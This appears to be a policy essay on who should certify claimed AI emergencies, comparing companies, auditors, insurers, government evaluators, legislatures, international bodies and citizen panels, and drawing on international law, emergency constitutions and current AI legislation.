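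These results don't show whether rivals would be more reckless than Anthropic, or whether its presence makes the race safer. Even if the staff are right about a Nobel-level discovery, they could be wrong about both. The public seems to distinguish between forecasting what AI will do and deciding what to do about it. Futurum Group's *Americans Want AI to Cure Cancer* discusses another Anthropic survey, in which only 15 percent of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used.

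## Who could certify an emergency instead

People who don't trust AI companies to judge their own emergencies need someone else to do it, but the other candidates have interests and weaknesses too. The problem is older than AI. Governments have long claimed that emergencies release them from their obligations, and lawyers have had to work out who may check those claims.

### Claims of necessity in international law

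In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia signed a treaty to dam the Danube together. Hungary stopped work on its share in 1989 and later argued that a "state of ecological necessity" justified this. It said the dams would destroy the river's wildlife and endanger the wells that supplied two-thirds of Budapest's water. The International Court of Justice decided the case, Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros, in 1997.

The Court accepted that necessity can excuse a state for breaking an obligation, but held that the state "is not the sole judge" of whether it qualifies. The state must have faced a grave and imminent peril to an essential interest, had no other way to protect that interest, and not helped cause the emergency. Its act must also not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state. Necessity never excuses a breach of the most fundamental rules of international law.

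The Court accepted that Hungary's environment was an essential interest but rejected the rest of Hungary's case. The damage Hungary feared was slow and uncertain, and the Court ruled that fear of a possible peril was not enough. Hungary could also have protected Budapest's water by dumping gravel in the river or purifying the water, and the Court didn't accept the higher cost of these measures as an excuse. Hungary had asked to speed up the project three months before suspending it, so the Court concluded that Hungary had helped create any emergency there was.

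An AI company that cited a reckless rival would have trouble meeting these conditions. It would have to show that milder courses wouldn't work, including ones that would cost it money, and explain why its own entry into the race hadn't contributed to the emergency. But a regulator bound by the Court's standard of proof could seldom halt an AI project in time. Hungary was trying to stop a project it thought dangerous, and it lost partly because nobody could yet establish the danger.

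In 2019 a panel of the World Trade Organization (WTO) applied a much looser standard. WTO rules let a country take any action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security in wartime or another international emergency. Russia used this exception to defend restrictions on goods crossing its territory, and argued that no panel could review its decision. The panel disagreed and decided for itself whether there was an emergency, as the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The Russia - Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019) recounts. It also required Russia to act in good faith, to say which security interests were at stake, and to choose measures that could plausibly protect them.

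The panel still ruled for Russia. It found that Russia's relations with Ukraine had amounted to an emergency since 2014, and considered it irrelevant who was responsible. Yet *Separating the Political from the Economic*, an economic analysis of the dispute, finds "obvious economic motivations" for the restrictions. An outside judge who asks only whether a claim is plausible gives little protection against motivated reasoners, who are good at building plausible cases.

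### Emergency constitutions

In a crisis, the Senate of the Roman Republic could ask the two consuls, who headed the government, to appoint a dictator. A consul could not appoint himself, so he lost power by agreeing that there was an emergency and had good reason to resist doing so. A dictator could serve for at most six months, and none of the roughly ninety appointed over three centuries stayed longer.

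An AI law could copy the Roman rule by barring a company from profiting from an emergency it declares. For example, a company that loosened its safeguards because of a reckless rival might have to pay the extra revenue into a public fund. A company that sincerely feared the rival would probably still loosen them.

The American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman designed an emergency constitution for the aftermath of terrorist attacks. The executive could act alone for a week or two, until the legislature could vote. A simple majority could then extend the emergency powers for two or three months. Each two-month extension after that would require a larger majority: 60 percent, then 70, then 80. If support held at 65 percent of legislators, the emergency would end after about five months.

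Ackerman would also give the opposition most of the seats on the committees overseeing the emergency, and access to every document. The opposition would have a reason to look for a false emergency because exposing one would help it politically. For an AI company, the equivalent would be a review panel made up mostly of known critics. These critics would be biased too, but they would notice weaknesses that the company's own staff had overlooked.

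One objection is that officials will invent emergencies to use powers already in place, much as Shue feared. Ackerman takes this seriously but thinks the rising majorities would contain it. The title of Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule's reply, *Self-Defeating Proposals* (2011), suggests that he was not persuaded by Ackerman's ideas on emergency powers.

### The price of an impartial judge

In *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, Vermeule (2012) also calls it a misleading half-truth that no one should be judge in their own case, a principle Locke used to justify government. In the United States, legislators set their own salaries, and federal judges rule on requests that they step aside for bias. Vermeule thinks such arrangements can be sensible, because the drawbacks of impartiality sometimes outweigh its benefits.

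Sometimes no impartial judge is available. Reformers often want independent commissions to draw electoral districts, but politicians create the commissions and can undo them. In 2011 Arizona's governor and state senate dismissed one commission's chair, whom the governor accused of favouring the other party.

Bayer (2007), in *The Rule of Necessity*, explains that an American judge with an interest in a case may hear it if virtually every other available judge has the same interest. This rule wouldn't help an AI company that argued everybody has a stake in AI, because a civil servant whose pension fund owns some technology shares doesn't have the same interest as the company's chief executive.

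Impartial people may know less about a question, since those with a stake in it have the most reason to study it. Medieval English juries came from the neighbourhood and might already know about the case, whereas modern courts exclude jurors who do. Impartial bodies may also be slow. Alexander Hamilton defended letting the president pardon traitors, even though they might be the president's own associates, because a quick pardon could end a rebellion before Congress had time to meet.

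Impartial referees are also expensive. In the early rounds of local tennis tournaments, players call the lines on their own side of the net because referees would cost too much. This works fairly well while each player depends on the other's honesty. Vermeule observes that self-serving calls become more common late in the match, when few points remain for retaliation. An AI company close to a decisive lead would be in a similar position.

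Expense is a weak argument against using outside referees for AI. A tennis tournament has dozens of matches, but there are only about five leading AI developers, and they can easily afford referees. AI companies also don't need a personal stake in the decision to make them act, since they are already eager to. Vermeule's points about expertise and speed are stronger, because outsiders may know less about a new model and may take months to learn about it.

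Where interested people have to keep the decision, he looks for "substitute protections", such as a harsher penalty for abuse or a stricter voting rule. For example, each house of Congress may expel its own members, but only by a two-thirds vote.

### What AI law leaves to the companies

Current AI laws define catastrophe but leave much of the certifying to companies. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to mitigate catastrophic risks, which *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) defines as risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A company can't raise these legal thresholds by rewriting its own policy, which is how Anthropic raised the threshold in its own definition of catastrophe.

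OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company complies with SB 53 and with the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI has to follow a procedure, but it still decides for itself whether a model has reached a threshold. It tests the model, consults experts and makes "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". If it accepts the remaining risk, it documents why, with advice from its internal Safety Advisory Group and from outside experts "as available and appropriate".

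*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on having companies adopt and publish their own safety frameworks. Publication helps outsiders notice when a company departs from its framework, but it helps less when the framework is vague or every company has a different one. Anterola and colleagues cite a count of twelve published policies, of which nine set capability thresholds and eight give conditions for halting development. They also note that OpenAI has a "critical" threshold for hacking ability, while Anthropic dropped hacking as a category in February 2026 without ever having set a threshold for it.

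One proposal is to set common minimum thresholds and a shared way of measuring them, while letting any company be stricter. For hacking and biological weapons, the measure would be expected harm, which is the number of attacks per year times the chance that each succeeds times the damage a successful attack does. Subtracting the harm that would happen without AI gives the AI's contribution. For automated AI research, the threshold would depend on whether AI progress had sped up beyond its past trend.

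A common threshold would stop companies from moving their own thresholds, but they could still understate their estimates of harm. If a company set each of the three factors 20 percent too low, it would report about half of the true harm (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). Even honest estimates vary widely. Anterola and colleagues start from about $500 billion of cybercrime damage a year, but the plausible range is $100 billion to $1 trillion. A one percent increase from AI would add between $1 billion and $10 billion. The same researchers found too little evidence to propose any number for biological weapons. A common threshold is therefore most useful if an outsider makes the estimates.

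### Comparing the candidates

The table gives rough judgments of seven possible certifiers. Access is how much of a company's confidential evidence a certifier could see, and accountability is who could punish or replace the certifier for a bad decision.

| Certifier | Independence | Expertise | Access | Speed | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company board or trust | Low for a board, better for a trust | Moderate | Full, if managers cooperate | Days | To shareholders, or to almost nobody |
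| Auditors paid by the company | Low if the company chooses them | High | Whatever the contract allows | Weeks | Can lose clients or a licence |
| Insurers | Moderate | High for familiar risks, low for new ones | Wide, as a condition of cover | Weeks | Lose their own money, up to a limit |
| Government evaluators | High from companies, low from politicians | Limited by staffing | Wide, if the law compels it | Weeks | To ministers and courts |
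| Legislatures | Mixed | Low | Wide, by subpoena | Months or years | To voters |
| International bodies | High from any one company | Borrowed from members | Whatever states allow | Often years | To member states |
| Representatives of the people endangered | High from companies | Low at first | Whatever the organisers provide | Weeks or months | Weak |

A board can act quickly and has full access to information, but its members often owe their seats to the people whose decisions they review. It is better suited to vetoing a bad argument quickly than to reassuring the public.

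*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. If each developer chooses its own auditor, it will probably prefer a lenient one, as factories in Gujarat did before the reforms there. In a statement on a federal bill, published by Capitol Releases, the nonprofit leader Andrew Freedman calls for a competitive market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes". Competition could improve verifiers' methods, but only if someone other than the developer chooses among them. It is also difficult to hold verifiers accountable for an outcome that may occur once or never.

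California's legislature has passed two bills that address part of the problem. As Lehane describes them, one would create a process for designating qualified independent assessors, and the other would set standards for auditors' independence. OpenAI endorsed both in September. Lehane concedes that AI companies "largely set their own rules" and prefers a federal requirement for independent assessment. In 2025, by contrast, he sought voluntary cooperation and exemption from state rules.

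Insurers have a financial reason to judge risk accurately, since they pay for accidents. They can refuse cover to a careless company or charge it more. But insurance can also make companies careless, because someone else will pay for their accidents, and insurers competing for customers sometimes underprice risks. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) thinks insurers could reduce catastrophic risks from AI if the law required developers to buy cover specifically for those risks. He would bar developers from relying on insurers they own outright, and would prefer a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own jointly. In a mutual, each developer would help pay for the others' accidents and so have a reason to check on them. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it didn't fund his research.

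The largest catastrophes exceed what any insurer can pay. Suppose an insurer with $20 billion covers a developer that has a one percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the insurer's expected loss is only $200 million, because it goes bankrupt after paying out its $20 billion. Its premiums would therefore reflect 2 percent of the expected damage. They would reflect even less of the damage from human extinction, so insurers are better judges of large accidents than of extinction risks.

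Government evaluators can have wide access without depending on the company for their fees. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a blueprint for federal regulation, notes that a compulsory assessment would be only as strong as CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. CAISI would need enough staff and equipment to keep up with every major release. The commentary also says that because there are roughly five leading developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those of a new private industry.

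Hashim and colleagues compare three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a release. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they would learn far more than visitors but might adopt the companies' aims, as FAA managers adopted Boeing's. The FRONTIER Act prescribes the least. It began in July as a bill for independent audits and incident reporting, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

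None of the three is law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, whereas OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra within a month of first warning about its hacking abilities. A legislature is too slow to certify individual emergencies, but it can decide in advance what counts as one and who should certify it.

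International bodies are usually slower still. The International Court of Justice ruled eight years after Hungary stopped work on the dams. States may also ignore a ruling they dislike. A post on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog expressed doubt that the United States would comply with a WTO panel ruling against its security tariffs. The European Union is in a stronger position because companies have to follow its rules to sell there. A worldwide body would be most useful for questions that no single country can answer credibly, such as whether a Chinese developer is as reckless as its American competitors claim.

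The people an AI catastrophe would kill also have a strong interest in whether an emergency is declared, but theirs differs from the company's. They would bear the harm if the company wrongly went ahead, and might lose medicines or jobs if it wrongly stopped. A panel of citizens chosen by lot could weigh both risks. Its members couldn't estimate how likely a model was to help a terrorist, but they could judge how much risk is acceptable, a moral question on which engineers have no special authority. Whoever briefed the panel could still steer it, so the company's critics would need equal time to brief it.

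These strengths suggest dividing the work. Evaluators could estimate the danger, a panel or legislature could set the threshold for an emergency, and a regulator could compare the two. No one would then both estimate the danger and set the threshold. A company could still raise the alarm, since it often knows first, but its declaration would take effect only after others had confirmed it.

In the earlier invented example, one claimed emergency in 100 is real. A yes from an interested judge, such as the company, multiplies the odds that the emergency is real by three, while a yes from a disinterested judge multiplies them by 18. If one disinterested judge confirms the company's claim, the chance that the emergency is real rises to about 35 percent. If two do, and their errors are independent, it rises to about 91 percent. The second confirmation would take more time but greatly reduce false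 alarms.

### Governments as interested parties

On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order directed national security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to design a system through which developers could volunteer unreleased models for review.

Ten days later, as Lawfare described in October, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Before then, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the voluntary programme had become involuntary licensing.

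The government may have been right about the danger, since the withdrawn models belonged to the same class as Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at hacking. But the decision process gave outsiders little reason for confidence. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban on foreigners using one of the models, Claude Fable 5, "chaotic". Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described interventions in individual companies "without clear rules".

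The administration completed its testing framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Information reported in November that officials were still refusing to release details. There may be good security reasons to hide the test questions, since a developer could train its model to pass them. Those reasons don't obviously justify hiding who decides, what standard they use and how a company can appeal.

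Governments have interests of their own, which may include beating China, equipping their armed forces, winning an election or punishing a company they dislike. A writer on the site that hosts Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected punishment in this case, because the administration had been feuding with Anthropic over limits on the military use of Claude. The suspicion is unproven, but a government could answer it only by publishing its reasons.

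A government, like a company, can err in either direction. It might overstate a model's danger to gain control over its developer, or understate it because the army wants the model. All three bills would place the regulator in the Commerce Department, which also ordered Anthropic's withdrawal. Even a formally independent agency might not stay independent. Vermeule cites evidence that American presidents typically control such agencies' policies by the end of their first term.

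The remedy is to avoid giving one part of government the final decision. Courts could review a decision to block a model, and the evaluators could publish their findings separately from the official who acts on them. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so a state could still require safeguards that the federal regulator had waived. If several regulators can each forbid a release, they will sometimes block a safe model, but this would still be less dangerous than letting several companies each decide whether to release a model.

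### Limiting a certifier nobody can replace

Until Congress acts, companies will keep certifying much of their own conduct. Even under a good law, they may have to do so in a fast-moving crisis, because nobody else will know enough in time. Several rules could limit the damage from self-certification.

When evidence is thin, as it usually is for a catastrophe that has never happened, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. That should be whoever benefits from the conclusion. A company that wants to loosen its safeguards because of a rival should have to show that the rival is dangerous, and one that wants to avoid stricter safeguards should have to show that its own model is below the capability threshold. OpenAI has sometimes accepted the second burden by treating models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. But a company that also judges whether it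 has met the burden can persuade itself that it has. Specifying the required evidence in advance, such as a test that two outside teams have repeated, makes this harder.

An expiry date stops an exception from continuing merely because nobody has ended it, but it helps little if the person who approved the exception also decides whether to renew it. Suppose a certifier approves 30 percent of false emergencies. Three independent reviews would all approve a false emergency only about 3 percent of the time. But someone reviewing her own decision will probably repeat her first mistake, so the true figure might be close to 30 percent. Renewal should therefore require either someone else's approval or, as in Ackerman's plan, wider agreement each time.

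Published reasons give outsiders something to check. The WTO panel expected a more detailed explanation the less a situation resembled war, and an AI company could similarly be required to give a more specific account the more speculative the emergency. Since a motivated reasoner can always supply reasons, the most useful ones are predictions. If a company says it must release a model now because a rival will release a worse one within six months, anyone can check six months later. After a few such predictions, outsiders would have a track record for judging the next claim. OpenAI already documents the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its justification for accepting a risk. Publishing those conditions would let others notice when they arose.

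Liability reduces what a certifier gains by declaring an emergency. Hungary conceded that even a genuine state of necessity would not have freed it from compensating Czechoslovakia. An AI company could likewise be required to compensate people harmed by its models even if it was right to act. This would be fairer to the victims and would make the company weigh their losses when deciding whether to act on the emergency. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The Institute for Security and Technology regards liability for severe harms as the backstop that would give a company's other duties real consequences, but notes that the blueprint it reviewed states this only as a principle.

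Compensation can't deter a company from risking more than it owns, and nobody can sue after human extinction. A law could partly correct for this by charging companies for near misses, such as the July break-in at Hugging Face, in proportion to the harm that might have followed. Courts would have to estimate that harm, but they could examine records and witnesses from an event that had actually happened.
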